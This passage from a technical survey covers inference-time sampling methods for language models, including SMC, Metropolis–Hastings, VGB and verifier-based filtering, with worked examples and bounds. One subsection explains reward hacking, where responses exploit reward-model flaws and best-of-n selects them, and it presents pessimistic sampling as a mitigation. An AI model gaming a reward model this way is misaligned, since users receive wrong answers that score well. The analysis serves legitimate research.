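Suppose the two-token example is run with 1,000 particles, with the base model as the proposal and the same wrong estimate of 0.2 after A. The base model starts about 800 particles with A and 200 with B. Weighting them by 0.2 and 0.5 and resampling leaves about 615 and 385, the same wrong split that token-by-token tilting produces. The base model then extends about 62 of the A particles to Ay and 192 of the B particles to Bx. Each Ay particle has weight 1 / 0.2 = 5 and each Bx particle has weight 1 / 0.5 = 2, so the totals are about 308 and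 385. This restores the 4 to 5 ratio because the weights are divided by the same wrong estimate that multiplied them at the previous step.

This cancellation happens for any positive estimates, so SMC converges to the right target as the number of particles grows. With a finite number it is biased, because each particle's chance of being kept depends on which others happen to be present. With one particle, resampling has no effect, and SMC returns a sample from the base model, which is correct 18% of the time.

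Resampling adds noise, so implementations usually skip it while the weights are similar. They monitor the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, which is $N$ when all weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. Loula and colleagues suggest resampling when it falls below a threshold such as $N/3$. For Python code, they have each particle write a full line before the next comparison, since half a line of one program is hard to compare fairly with a whole line of another.

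The proposal can also use the estimates. If it tilts token by token, the chosen token cancels out of the weight, leaving the per-step constant $C(s)$ introduced earlier, with $\hat h$ as the prefix score. Loula and colleagues use this form for constraints that are quick to check, such as a grammar, and apply slower checks, such as running the partial program, only through the weights.

#### Rejecting single tokens adaptively

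Computing the tilted proposal normally means checking every token in the vocabulary. Adaptive rejection avoids this for pass/fail constraints. The sampler draws a token from the base model and checks it. If the token fails, the sampler removes it from the vocabulary and draws again. The accepted token follows exactly the base model's distribution restricted to permitted tokens, because removing forbidden tokens leaves the proportions among the others unchanged. After A in the example, where y is permitted and has probability 0.1, ordinary rejection takes 10 draws on average and adaptive rejection takes 1.9.

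Used alone, this method blocks forbidden tokens faster but has the same bias towards dead ends. Correcting the bias requires the weight $C(s)$, here the total probability of the permitted tokens, which the sampler has not computed. But SMC also works with random weights as long as they are right on average. For example, if ordinary rejection continues until a second token passes, and this takes $k$ draws in all, then $1/(k-1)$ is an unbiased estimate of $C(s)$. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* combines adaptive rejection with unbiased weight estimates for use within SMC.

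#### Refreshing duplicated particles

After several rounds of resampling, many particles may be copies of one ancestor. A standard remedy is to alter the copies with moves that leave the current target distribution unchanged. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for blocks of tokens and estimates the future value of a block with short rollouts. The method reaches 87.8% on the HumanEval coding benchmark with Qwen2.5-7B. Its SMC weights target a reward-tilted version of low-temperature sampling, while its moves target a reward-tilted power distribution and apply only to duplicates with low reward, so the combined method has no single target distribution that it would converge to with more computation.

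### How many particles are enough?

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a bound for SMC that uses the base model as its proposal. It requires two conditions. The target must never multiply a next-token probability by more than $C$, the step-level coverage. And for each prefix length, the chi-square divergence of the target's prefix distribution $\pi^*$ from the estimated one $\hat\pi$, which is proportional to $p(s)\hat h(s)$, must be at most $D$. This divergence is the average of $\pi^*(s)/\hat\pi(s)$ under the target, minus 1. In the two-token example with the faulty estimate it is 0.12 after the first token. The guarantee is

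$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\frac{T^2\, C\,(D+1)}{N}}.$$

For 100 steps, coverage 2, chi-square divergence 1 and a total variation distance of 0.1, the bound requires $N = 10{,}000 \times 2 \times 2 / 0.01$, or 4 million particles. Golowich and colleagues derive it from a more detailed theorem that requires 7.9 million, so the bound appears to drop a factor of two.

With these settings, the bound drops below 1, the largest possible total variation distance, only at 40,000 particles, so it gives no information about a run with 32. Loula and colleagues use 10 particles in their main experiments, and Golowich and colleagues use between 2 and 128. The theorem gives a number of particles that is always sufficient under its assumptions, but a particular task may need far fewer. Even if a run with 32 particles improves accuracy, its output distribution may still be far from the target.

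The known lower bounds are much smaller. Golowich and colleagues prove that SMC can need on the order of $\sqrt T$ particles even when the values are perfect and the coverage is 2. They also prove that if the estimates can be wrong by a factor of up to about 20, any method that decides which particles to keep without using later estimates needs at least roughly $\log T/(4\log\log T)$ particles. The number must therefore grow with length, but this formula gives only 1.3 particles for a million steps. For 100 steps, the known bounds allow the number of particles needed to be nearly anything from about ten to a few million.

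Golowich and colleagues' variant of SMC picks a particle at random, extends it with a token from the base model, and keeps the result with probability $\hat h(sx)/(\eta\,\hat h(s))$, where the constant $\eta$ is large enough to keep this below 1. It repeats this until it has $N$ new particles. Whether an extension is kept doesn't depend on the other particles, and the error bound becomes $\sum_t \sqrt{D_t}/\sqrt N$, where $D_t$ is the chi-square divergence at length $t$. If the value estimates are exact, the error is zero even with one particle. In the three-letter construction, with 100 letters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 2,200 particles guarantee a distance of 0.1, compared with 1.6 million for ordinary SMC.

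Another variant assumes that every value estimate is within a constant factor of the true value. It runs SMC to completion, accepts or rejects the result based on the run's estimate of $Z$, and starts again after a rejection. The number of particles then needs to grow only linearly with $T$, up to logarithmic factors, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of particles.

The most harmful error for any of these methods is estimating a value near zero for a prefix that could succeed, because SMC then drops the particle permanently. Such estimates make the chi-square divergence very large, so Golowich and colleagues also give a version of the theorem that sets aside a small fraction of badly underestimated prefixes. This version adds the target probability of those prefixes to the error bound, and using more particles does not remove that term.

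#### The 1/T condition

Zhu and Lu's guarantee for SMC uses local error instead. If one token never changes the estimate by more than a factor of $L$ in either direction, and local errors are at most a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, then the number of particles sufficient for a total variation distance of $\delta$ is

$$N = \frac{L^6\, T\,(1+\varepsilon)^{6(T-1)}}{2\delta}.$$

With $L = 2$, 100 steps and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives about 12 million particles at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and about $10^{17}$ at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, the exponential factor stays bounded and the running time is polynomial in the length. Zhu and Lu also prove that some such condition is necessary, because in the worst case any sampler that can only draw tokens from the base model and query the estimates needs time of order $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$.

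Both expressions would also stay polynomial with an error of order $(\log T)/T$, so order $1/T$ is not a sharp boundary. The condition on $L$ rules out pass/fail potentials, because a response with potential zero makes the ratio infinite. In the two-token example, $L$ is about 4.5 with the softer tilt at $\beta = 0.5$.

In the worst case here, local errors all go in the same direction, and estimates early in the response are wrong by an exponentially large factor. In the three-letter construction, local errors are about 5% at every length, but no estimate is ever off by more than 10%. Zhu and Lu's bound grows exponentially for this construction, while Golowich and colleagues' grows polynomially. A developer choosing between value models should therefore care more about error relative to the true value than about agreement between neighbouring estimates, although agreement is easier to measure.

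### Metropolis–Hastings on whole responses

Metropolis–Hastings starts with a complete response and repeatedly proposes a change, which it accepts or rejects. In the version that Faria and Smith use, called QAlign, each step does the following:

1. Pick a position in the current response $w$ uniformly at random.
2. Delete everything from that position on and let the base model write a new ending, giving $w'$.
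3. Move to $w'$ with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\Phi(w')}{\Phi(w)}\cdot\frac{|w|}{|w'|}\right\},$$
and otherwise keep $w$.

The base model's probabilities do not appear because the same factors occur in both the target and the proposal, so they cancel. The ratio of lengths corrects for the choice of position, since each position is more likely to be chosen in a shorter response. The method uses no value estimates, so errors in them cannot affect it. It also does not need the model's probabilities, only the ability to have the model continue a given text, which some commercial interfaces allow.

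In the two-token example with the hard constraint, a chain at Ay moves to Bx if it picks the first position and the base model then writes Bx. This happens with probability 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, and the reverse move has probability 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04. In the long run the two moves are equally frequent, so Ay and Bx occur in the ratio 4 to 5. The chain's distribution matches the target only in the limit, and here its distance from the target shrinks by 9% per step. A chain that starts at Ay needs 43 steps to get within 0.01 of the target, whereas rejection sampling returns an exact sample after 5.6 draws on average.

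The advantage appears when responses are long, rewards are graded and most of a good response is worth keeping. But keeping the beginning of a response can also make the chain slow. In a 200-token response, only one proposal in 200 changes the first token, and the chain accepts it only if the entirely new response does well. If the opening commits the response to the wrong approach, the chain may spend a long time rewriting endings.

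With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a reward model trained for the task, Faria and Smith's method raised accuracy on the GSM8K word problems by 35% relative to a single response. Unlike best-of-n, it did not deteriorate with more computation. The answer came from a majority vote over the responses in the chain, so the gain reflects both sampling and voting.

Zhu and Lu put value estimates back into the proposal. Their chain proposes a complete new response, generated by token-by-token tilting, and accepts it with a probability set by the ratio of its importance weight to that of the current response. In the example with the faulty estimate, the weights are 0.13 for Ay and 0.26 for Bx, so the chain always accepts a move from Ay to Bx and accepts the reverse half the time. Each step now reduces the distance to the target by 69%. If the chain starts from a tilted sample, two steps reduce the distance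 from 0.171 to 0.016.

The number of chain steps grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, whereas the number of SMC particles in Zhu and Lu's bound grows in proportion to $1/\delta$. This again assumes local errors of order $1/T$, and it holds only with high probability. When each step is a whole sentence, the method draws on the order of $T^2$ candidates per step to approximate the tilted distribution, so its total time grows roughly as $T^3$.

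### A random walk that can delete tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues' own remedy, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), walks up and down the tree of prefixes. At prefix $s$ it stays put with probability 1/2. Otherwise it chooses between these moves with probability proportional to their weights:

- delete the last token, with weight $\hat h(s)$;
- append token $x$, with weight $p(x \mid s)\,\hat h(sx)$.

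The walk cannot delete anything at the prompt, and it can only move backward from a finished response. The method generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for turning approximate counting into sampling.

The finished responses have the right proportions because, in the long run, the walk crosses each edge of the tree equally often in both directions. For the edge between $s$ and $sx$, the rate is proportional to $p(sx)\hat h(sx)$. A finished response $w$ has only one edge, so if the walk uses the true potential there, it visits $w$ in proportion to $p(w)\Phi(w)$, whatever the estimates at unfinished prefixes. In the two-token example with the faulty estimate of 0.2 after A, the long-run weights are 0.26 for the prompt, 0.24 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.08 for Ay and 0.10 for Bx. The estimate changes how often the walk visits A but not the ratio of Ay to Bx.

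A sampler that can delete tokens can also use information that arrives late. In the delayed-value construction, the estimates cannot help choose the next bit, but they show afterwards whether that bit was good. When the walk moves, it deletes the latest bit with probability 0.65 if that bit is 0 and 0.41 if it is 1.

The main theorem assumes that the true potential is available for finished responses and that every other estimate is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth. This factor can be large, such as 2, and need not shrink as responses get longer. Under these assumptions, on the order of $T^2(1+\varepsilon)^4\log(1/\delta)$ steps, up to further logarithms, are enough to bring the distribution over finished responses within $\delta$ of the target. However, the walk may stop at an unfinished prefix, and its guaranteed chance of stopping at a finished response is only $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)T)$,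 or one in 1,600 for 100 tokens and a factor of 2. Repeating the walk until it stops at a finished response raises the total to order $T^3$ steps, but making it spend more time at finished responses brings the total back to order $T^2$. These steps must run one after another, whereas SMC can extend all its particles in parallel and needs only $T$ rounds.

A value model trained on rollouts will rarely be accurate at every prefix. Under a condition on average error, Rohatgi and colleagues prove the weaker result that, except for a set of responses with total target probability $\delta$, every response keeps at least a fraction $\delta/(48T(1+\varepsilon)^2)$ of its target probability. With $T = 100$ tokens, $1+\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that fraction is one in 192,000. Typical responses therefore keep some probability, but the bound allows their proportions to be far from the target's.

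### Why the cost grows with the square of the length

If the estimates were exact, $T$ queries would be enough to sample a binary string of length $T$. With inexact estimates, the random walk needs about $T^2$ queries, as does SMC under the best bounds. In 2010 Thomas Hayes and Alistair Sinclair asked whether any algorithm could do better. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2026) proves that none can, apart from logarithmic factors. When the estimates are exact for complete strings but may be off by a constant factor for partial ones, no algorithm that makes substantially fewer than $T^2/\log^2 T$ queries can always get within a total variation distance of 0.1 of the target.

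Constant-factor errors can therefore increase the number of queries needed by nearly a factor of $T$. The proof constructs a case in which it takes that many queries to find one bit of information about the first token, and a sampler that does not find it gets the first token's probability wrong. Real value models may be more helpful than the one in this construction, and the theorem does not apply to a sampler that is given in advance a small family of distributions containing the target. Golowich and colleagues use that exception to analyse test-time training, which updates the model while it works on a problem.

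### Experiments with VGB

For their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues changed the algorithm so that the walk stops at the first finished response it reaches. This saves time but, as they acknowledge, biases the output. In the two-token example with the faulty estimate, this version returns Ay 51.6% of the time, which is closer to the target's 44.4% than the 61.5% from token-by-token tilting. More steps would not close the remaining gap.

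On the three-letter task with value models trained on rollouts, VGB had a lower KL divergence from the target than token-by-token tilting, and its advantage grew with length. In another synthetic task, the values at many positions were parities of earlier bits, which are hard for neural networks to learn, and later positions revealed these parities. VGB found correct responses faster than token-by-token tilting, and the gap again grew with length.

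The bracket-matching task used a small Transformer trained from scratch on balanced strings of 32 brackets, in which 80% of the brackets were square and 20% round. Rohatgi and colleagues gave it a 16-character prefix of only round brackets, on which it made many more mistakes. They compared VGB with block best-of-N and block rejection sampling, which choose among blocks of tokens, using five block lengths and five numbers of candidates. No setting of either baseline beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct answers.

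Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with token-by-token tilting on an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which wrote test cases for a Python function. Both samplers used a trained value model and checked the final answer, so the researchers compared the distributions of 1,000 correct outputs. Averaged over 20 repetitions, the error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 for VGB (standard error 8.0) and 92.2 for tilting (standard error 6.6), a difference of about two standard errors. The samplers were about equally accurate on the distribution of object types in the test cases, and the fraction of distinct outputs was nearly the same, 0.374 for VGB and 0.370 for tilting.

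VGB can also run without a trained value model. In the letter-avoidance task, Rohatgi and colleagues used the estimate $\alpha^{k}$ for any prefix with $k$ tokens to go and no "e" so far. The constant $\alpha$ does not affect token-by-token tilting, which simply blocks the letter, but it controls how likely VGB is to delete a token. Across a wide range of $\alpha$, GPT-4o-mini chose VGB's sentences as the more coherent ones more often than it chose those from blocking, and a larger Qwen model assigned VGB's sentences higher probability. Most of these improvements required extra computation. The evidence supports the theory's prediction about error build-up, but it comes from small models and short outputs.

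### Experiments with SMC

Loula and colleagues tested SMC on more practical tasks, with 10 particles and checks tailored to each task. The check on planning goals ran a simulation, and the Python check ran the partial program on a test case to look for errors. The SQL check confirmed that each column belonged to the relevant table, and the chemistry check validated partial molecules. Molecules were scored on drug-likeness and the other tasks on accuracy.

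| Task | Base model | Base model's score | SMC's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a planning goal formally | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.063 | 0.419 |
| Python for data science | Llama 3 70B | 0.213 | 0.407 |
| Questions to SQL queries | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.531 | 0.620 |
| Writing drug-like molecules | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.132 | 0.577 |

On every task except SQL, SMC with the smaller model beat a model more than eight times as large. Part of this gain comes from information the unassisted models lacked, since they could not run the code or simulation. Loula and colleagues therefore removed the components one at a time. The task-specific checks made a large difference except in SQL, where their effect was small. Resampling helped in every task except SQL. Correcting the bias of grammar-constrained decoding gave modest gains and never hurt.

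The comparison with importance weighting best isolates the effect of SMC, because both methods used the same target, checks and weights. SMC did at least as well with a tenth as many particles in three tasks, and it did better with a fifth as many in the planning task. The checks rarely added more than 30 milliseconds per token.

Loula and colleagues also estimated each method's KL divergence from the target, up to a constant shared by all methods. Omitting the weight corrections increased the divergence in all four tasks, and resampling reduced it in the Python and planning tasks. These estimates come from 100 runs on one representative problem per task. They are consistent with the accuracy results, but four problems are too few to establish that a closer match to the target caused the higher accuracy.

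### Choosing a sampler

The choice depends mainly on how often the base model succeeds, what the sampler can check before the response is finished, and how much of the work can run in parallel.

| Situation | Suitable sampler | Does it reach the target? |
|---|---|---|
| The base model succeeds at least a few times in a hundred | Rejection of whole responses | Exactly |
| Values are almost exact, or one acceptable answer is enough | Token-by-token tilting | Only with exact values |
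| A quick check can rule out single tokens, but checking the whole vocabulary is too slow | Adaptive rejection with weights, inside SMC | As the number of particles grows |
| Useful checks or estimates arrive during generation, and many responses can run in parallel | SMC | As the number of particles grows |
| The same, with very accurate values | SMC with rejection at each step | As the number of particles grows, or at once with exact values |
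| No usable values, graded rewards, and access only to generated text | Metropolis–Hastings with rewritten endings | As the number of steps grows |
| Fairly accurate values, and the proportions must be very precise | Metropolis–Hastings with tilted proposals | As the number of steps grows |
| Values are within a constant factor but late or systematically biased, and sequential computation is acceptable | VGB | As the number of steps grows, if it does not stop at the first finished response |

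## Rare correct answers and verifiers that make mistakes

A perfect sampler reproduces its target distribution, including the target's faults. If the base model almost never writes a correct answer, finding one takes a lot of computation or information from outside the model. If the verifier accepts wrong answers, the target includes them, and a better sampler will not remove them.

### What rarity costs

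With a pass/fail potential, the KL divergence of the target from the base model is $\log(1/Z)$, where $Z$ is the base model's success probability. The divergence is 1.715 nats (units for natural logarithms) in the two-token example and 11.5 nats at a success probability of $10^{-5}$. Rejection sampling needs ten times as many draws for each additional 2.3 nats.

Sequence-level coverage, as Rohatgi and colleagues define it, is exactly $1/Z$ here. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from average coverage, the ratio of target to base probability averaged over responses drawn from the target. The two are equal for a pass/fail potential and differ for graded ones. In the exponential-tilt example at $\beta = 0.5$, the largest ratio (sequence-level coverage) is 3.44 and the average is 2.30. On long text, the largest ratio can be exponentially large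 while the average stays small.

Factors at each step multiply, so doubling at every step gives a factor of $2^H$ over $H$ steps. Likewise, a factor of 100,000 spread evenly over 50 tokens is only about 1.26 per token, and a sampler with good value estimates wastes little work on it.

The rare event can also be a single token. Suppose the target requires a response to contain a stray Chinese character, which has probability $2 \times 10^{-7}$ at each of 50 positions, or about $10^{-5}$ per response. If none has appeared before the last position, the exact rule must raise the probability of one there to 1, a factor of 5 million. Drawing tokens until one passes would take millions of attempts, but a sampler with access to the model's probabilities can pick the character directly.

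An average success rate doesn't show how rare success is on particular prompts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% on 128 problems from the MATH set. If every problem had that success rate, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The measured rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

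### Can steering reach answers that filtering cannot?

A response with zero base probability has zero target probability, whatever its potential. Exact zeros are unusual because sampling at a positive temperature gives every response some probability, as Geuter and colleagues note. They arise when a decoder considers only the most likely tokens, as FUDGE does with its top 200. But a success probability of $10^{-12}$ is also effectively zero for someone who can draw only a million samples.

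This problem motivates one argument for steering, which is that rejection sampling, tree search and SMC are passive. They only redistribute probability among responses that the base model happened to generate, so they fail if none of those are good. The h-transform instead changes the generation process, so it can move probability toward responses that the target distribution favors.

The exact versions of filtering and steering have the same support, meaning the set of responses they can produce, because both draw from the same target. Multiplying a token's base probability by a ratio of values cannot raise it from zero.

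When correct answers are rare, rejection sampling has to generate far more text than steering with exact values. Suppose the base model writes 20 random bits and only one string is acceptable. Rejection sampling needs about a million strings on average, or 21 million bits, while steering writes 20 bits. This saving comes entirely from already having the values. If they have to be estimated from base model rollouts, it takes about a million rollouts to see one success. The search then happens during estimation instead of sampling, which saves computation only if the sampler reuses the estimates.

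The best reply in defence of steering is that a value function can bring in knowledge from elsewhere. A parser can tell which brackets are still open without any rollouts. A value model trained on easier problems, or a classifier trained on human proofs, might recognise a good opening that the base model produces once in ten thousand attempts. In that case, the passive-filtering argument is right about what a limited budget can achieve but wrong about support. However, a value model has the least training data on these rare prefixes, so its estimates there may be poor.

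Knowledge can also come from another model that generates the candidates. Geuter and colleagues use a weight correction with a small, fast model, and the same correction would work with a specialist that generates the rare answers more often. In their bound, the number of candidates grows in proportion to one plus the chi-square divergence of the base model from the model that generates the candidates.

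Another model helps with rare answers only if it succeeds where the base model fails, and language models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar finds a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on 128 MATH problems, 38 of which both models solve less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models adds 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 it would add if their failures were independent. Software agents also share failures. All 175 systems submitted to the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark failed on the same 26 of its 500 issues.

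### Updating the model during the search

Test-time training uses partial responses and the feedback they receive to update a model's weights while it works on a problem. AlphaProof, the first AI system to reach silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, used reinforcement learning in this way.

Golowich and colleagues model the update as prior knowledge about the target. Without such knowledge, a sampler whose value estimates are off by a constant factor needs nearly $T^2$ queries for a response of length $T$. Now suppose it knows a set $\mathcal{F}$ of distributions that includes the target. Their theorem says that the number of queries it needs is at most of order

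$$|\Sigma|\, T \sqrt{\log |\mathcal{F}|},$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the size of the vocabulary, times factors that depend mainly on the estimation error and the desired accuracy. This grows more slowly than $T^2$ if $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ does. For strings of 1,000 bits and a million candidate distributions, the expression gives about 7,400, compared with a million for $T^2$. The omitted factors are large, however. The detailed bound includes $R^{12}$ when estimates are within a factor of $R$, and this is 4,096 for $R = 2$. The theorem therefore describes how the number of queries grows and does not promise a saving at this length.

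The simplest version of the algorithm generates text from the average of all the candidate distributions in $\mathcal{F}$. At each token, it compares the average's probability for the prefix with an estimate of the target's probability. If the estimate is at least $2R$ times the average's probability, the algorithm discards every candidate inconsistent with the estimate. This removes at least half of the candidates, so with a million candidates, it can happen at most 20 times. The average over the remaining candidates plays the role of the updated weights, and a final rejection step corrects the output towards the original target.

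This algorithm has to go through the candidate distributions one by one, which is impossible when the candidates are all the distributions a neural network's weights could represent. The theorem also assumes that the estimates are accurate within a constant factor at every prefix, including those the base model hardly ever generates. It shows that knowing the structure of the target can replace queries, but not how to get good estimates where success is rare.

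### A perfect sampler that is right 15% of the time

Suppose 1% of the base model's answers are correct. A verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers (its true-positive rate) and 5% of the wrong ones (its false-positive rate). Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are correct and the verifier accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong answers. Only 90 of the 585 accepted answers are correct, so even a sampler that draws perfectly from the accepted answers is right just 15.4% of the time.

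Acceptance multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, from 1:99 to 18:99, or a probability of 15.4%. Raising the true-positive rate to 100% would increase the accuracy of accepted answers only to 16.8%. Reaching 90% accuracy would require lowering the false-positive rate to about 0.1%. If the base model were right half the time, the same verifier would give 94.7% accuracy, so a verifier that works well on moderately difficult questions can still accept mostly wrong answers on hard ones.

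Iyengar gives an exact formula for how accuracy approaches this ceiling. Let $a$ be the probability that a draw is both correct and accepted, and $s$ the probability that it is accepted. If a system draws $N$ answers and returns a random accepted one, or nothing if there are none, it succeeds with probability

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

Here $a = 0.009$ and $s = 0.0585$. The success rate is 7.0% with 10 draws and 15.3% with 100, and more draws barely change it. Yet 100 draws include at least one correct answer 63% of the time, and 1,000 draws almost always do.

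Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, stressed that this ceiling holds at any compute budget. They concluded that resampling cannot bring a weak model up to the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. They also found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten. One reason is that easy prompts usually produce an accepted answer within a few draws, so later acceptances come mostly from hard prompts, where most accepted answers are false positives.

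#### Error rates of real verifiers

Iyengar measured how often the original unit tests of the HumanEval coding benchmark accept programs that fail a more thorough test suite. The false-positive rate ranged from 1.5% for programs by Vicuna-7B to 31% for those by GPT-4o, and across 17 models it closely tracked the model's accuracy. A stronger model's wrong programs are closer to being right, so they pass more tests. Anyone who upgrades the generator therefore needs to measure the verifier's error rate again. Reward models showed a similar effect at a fixed score threshold, but it disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator.

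Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On the MATH-500 problems, a randomly chosen language-model judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine such judgements raised these rates to 95.5% and 53.4%. The ratio between them, which determines the ceiling, fell from 1.84 to 1.79. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of science questions, nine judgements cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates.

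Rejecting correct answers matters most when there are few draws. In Iyengar's data on SWE-Bench Verified, an agent's single attempt resolved 32.5% of issues. Discarding attempts that a language-model verifier scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the system had no other attempt to use when the verifier rejected a correct one.

Proof assistants and answer keys avoid many of these errors, but *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that most domains have no sound verifier. Without one, systems often take a majority vote among the sampled answers, which works only if the most common answer is correct. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the accuracy of majority voting levels off near 43%, although the samples eventually include a correct answer for 98% of problems.

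Even a reliable check on the final answer can reward a response whose derivation is unsound. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) describes a blinded audit of selected responses with correct numerical answers, in which only a small fraction had defensible derivations. A user who wants proofs needs a potential that checks the derivation.

### How far from the base model is it worth going?

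Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, combine rarity and verifier error by setting a limit $B$ on average coverage. If the base model succeeds with probability $s_0$, the best distribution within the limit is correct with probability

$$m(B) = s_0 + \sqrt{s_0(1-s_0)(B-1)},$$

until this reaches 1 at $B = 1/s_0$. Sampling from this distribution would require a perfect verifier. With an imperfect one, their samplers sometimes accept rejected answers at random to stay within the limit. The table applies their formulas to the case above, where 1% of the base model's answers are correct.

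| Limit on average coverage | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy with the imperfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 20.9% | 8.2% |
| 17.1 | 40.9% | 15.4% |
| 50 | 70.6% | 15.4% |
| 100 | 100% | 15.4% |

Mukherjee and colleagues divide the curve into three regimes. Up to a limit of 17.1, which is one over the verifier's acceptance rate, the sampler's accuracy and the best possible accuracy both rise, and the gap between them widens. Beyond 100, which is one over the base model's success rate, neither changes. They call the range in between the policy improvement regime, but the sampler does not improve there in this example because the verifier accepts more answers than are correct. A verifier that accepts fewer answers than are correct reverses the order of the two thresholds. The best possible accuracy then reaches 100% first, and the sampler's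 accuracy can keep rising toward it.

Youden's index $J$, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, summarises the verifier's quality and is 0.85 here. The final shortfall is $(1-s_0)(1-J s_0/s)$, where $s_0/s$ is the number of correct answers per accepted answer. Because that ratio is only 0.171, the shortfall is 84.6 percentage points despite the high index.

In tests with Qwen3 models, the measured curves followed the predicted regimes. The samplers require the rate at which the verifier accepts answers, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that using a wrong value changes the reward the samplers obtain.

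### When higher scores mean worse answers

With a pass/fail verifier whose error rates are fixed, extra draws eventually stop helping but do no harm. With graded rewards, they can reduce accuracy. Suppose 18% of a base model's responses are correct and get a reward of 1. One response in a thousand is wrong but exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets 2, and the remaining wrong responses get 0. Best-of-n is right 97% of the time with 27 draws, but only 37% of the time with 1,000, because the larger sample usually includes an exploit. Accuracy under the exponential tilt peaks at 76% near $\beta = 0.3$ and drops below 1% at $\beta = 0.1$. This effect is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

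Huang and colleagues bound the damage for best-of-n. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on base-model responses, and compare best-of-n with a distribution whose average coverage is $C$. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall in true reward is at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term falls because more draws make a good response more likely to appear. The second rises because best-of-n can make responses up to $n$ times as likely as they are under the base model, including those that the reward model scores far too high. With $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound reaches its minimum of 0.22 at about 217 draws. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the true shortfall grows like $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$.

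Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, penalises average coverage directly. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on a distribution's responses is at most $\varepsilon$ times the square root of that distribution's average coverage. Limiting coverage therefore limits how far the scores can mislead. The resulting target is

$$\pi(w) = p(w)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(w) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

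where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm estimates $\lambda$ from a batch of responses and then uses rejection sampling.

Weights here grow linearly with the score instead of exponentially. In the example with the exploit, the best setting is $\beta = 0.182$, which gives $\lambda = 0$ and an accuracy of 98.9%. The exploit then gets twice the weight of a correct response, compared with 29 times at the exponential tilt's best setting. Rejection sampling needs 11 draws on average for the linear target and 121 for the exponential one. A badly chosen $\beta$ can still ruin the result, since at $\beta = 0.001$ the linear target puts all its probability on the exploit.

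Huang and colleagues prove that the right $\beta$ gives a shortfall of order $\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$, or 0.04 with the numbers above, and that no algorithm can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor. For any fixed $\beta$, the guarantee does not get worse with more draws, so users can increase computation without retuning $\beta$. But choosing the right $\beta$ requires knowing $C$ and $\varepsilon$, and users rarely know both.

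Huang and colleagues compared the pessimistic method with best-of-n on the small model Phi-3-Mini, using three question sets with four reward models each. The pessimistic method had higher average accuracy in eight of the twelve combinations, though many differences were not statistically significant. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the error margin. The setup gave the pessimistic method an advantage, because that method used the best $\beta$ for each combination while best-of-n always used 8,192 draws.

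Huang and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because answers in every task were graded pass/fail. With such grading, average and sequence-level coverage are equal for the ideal target, and their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen number of draws is already close to optimal. They expect a larger difference when the true reward also depends on the quality of the derivation, but they did not test this.

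## What the Schrödinger bridge adds for a token-by-token model

The idea of steering as transport, or moving probability towards good answers, comes from diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images. There, the Schrödinger bridge describes the smallest change to a random process that gives it a chosen start and end distribution. A base model writing tokens is also a random process, so the bridge applies to text. With a fixed prompt, however, its solution is the exact next-token rule, and the optimisation that makes bridges difficult is not needed.

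### Random motion with a drift

A diffusion model turns noise into an image through many small random steps. Its state $X_t$ is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel. Over a short time $\delta$, the state changes to

$$X_{t+\delta} = X_t + b_t(X_t)\,\delta + \sigma\sqrt{\delta}\,\varepsilon,$$

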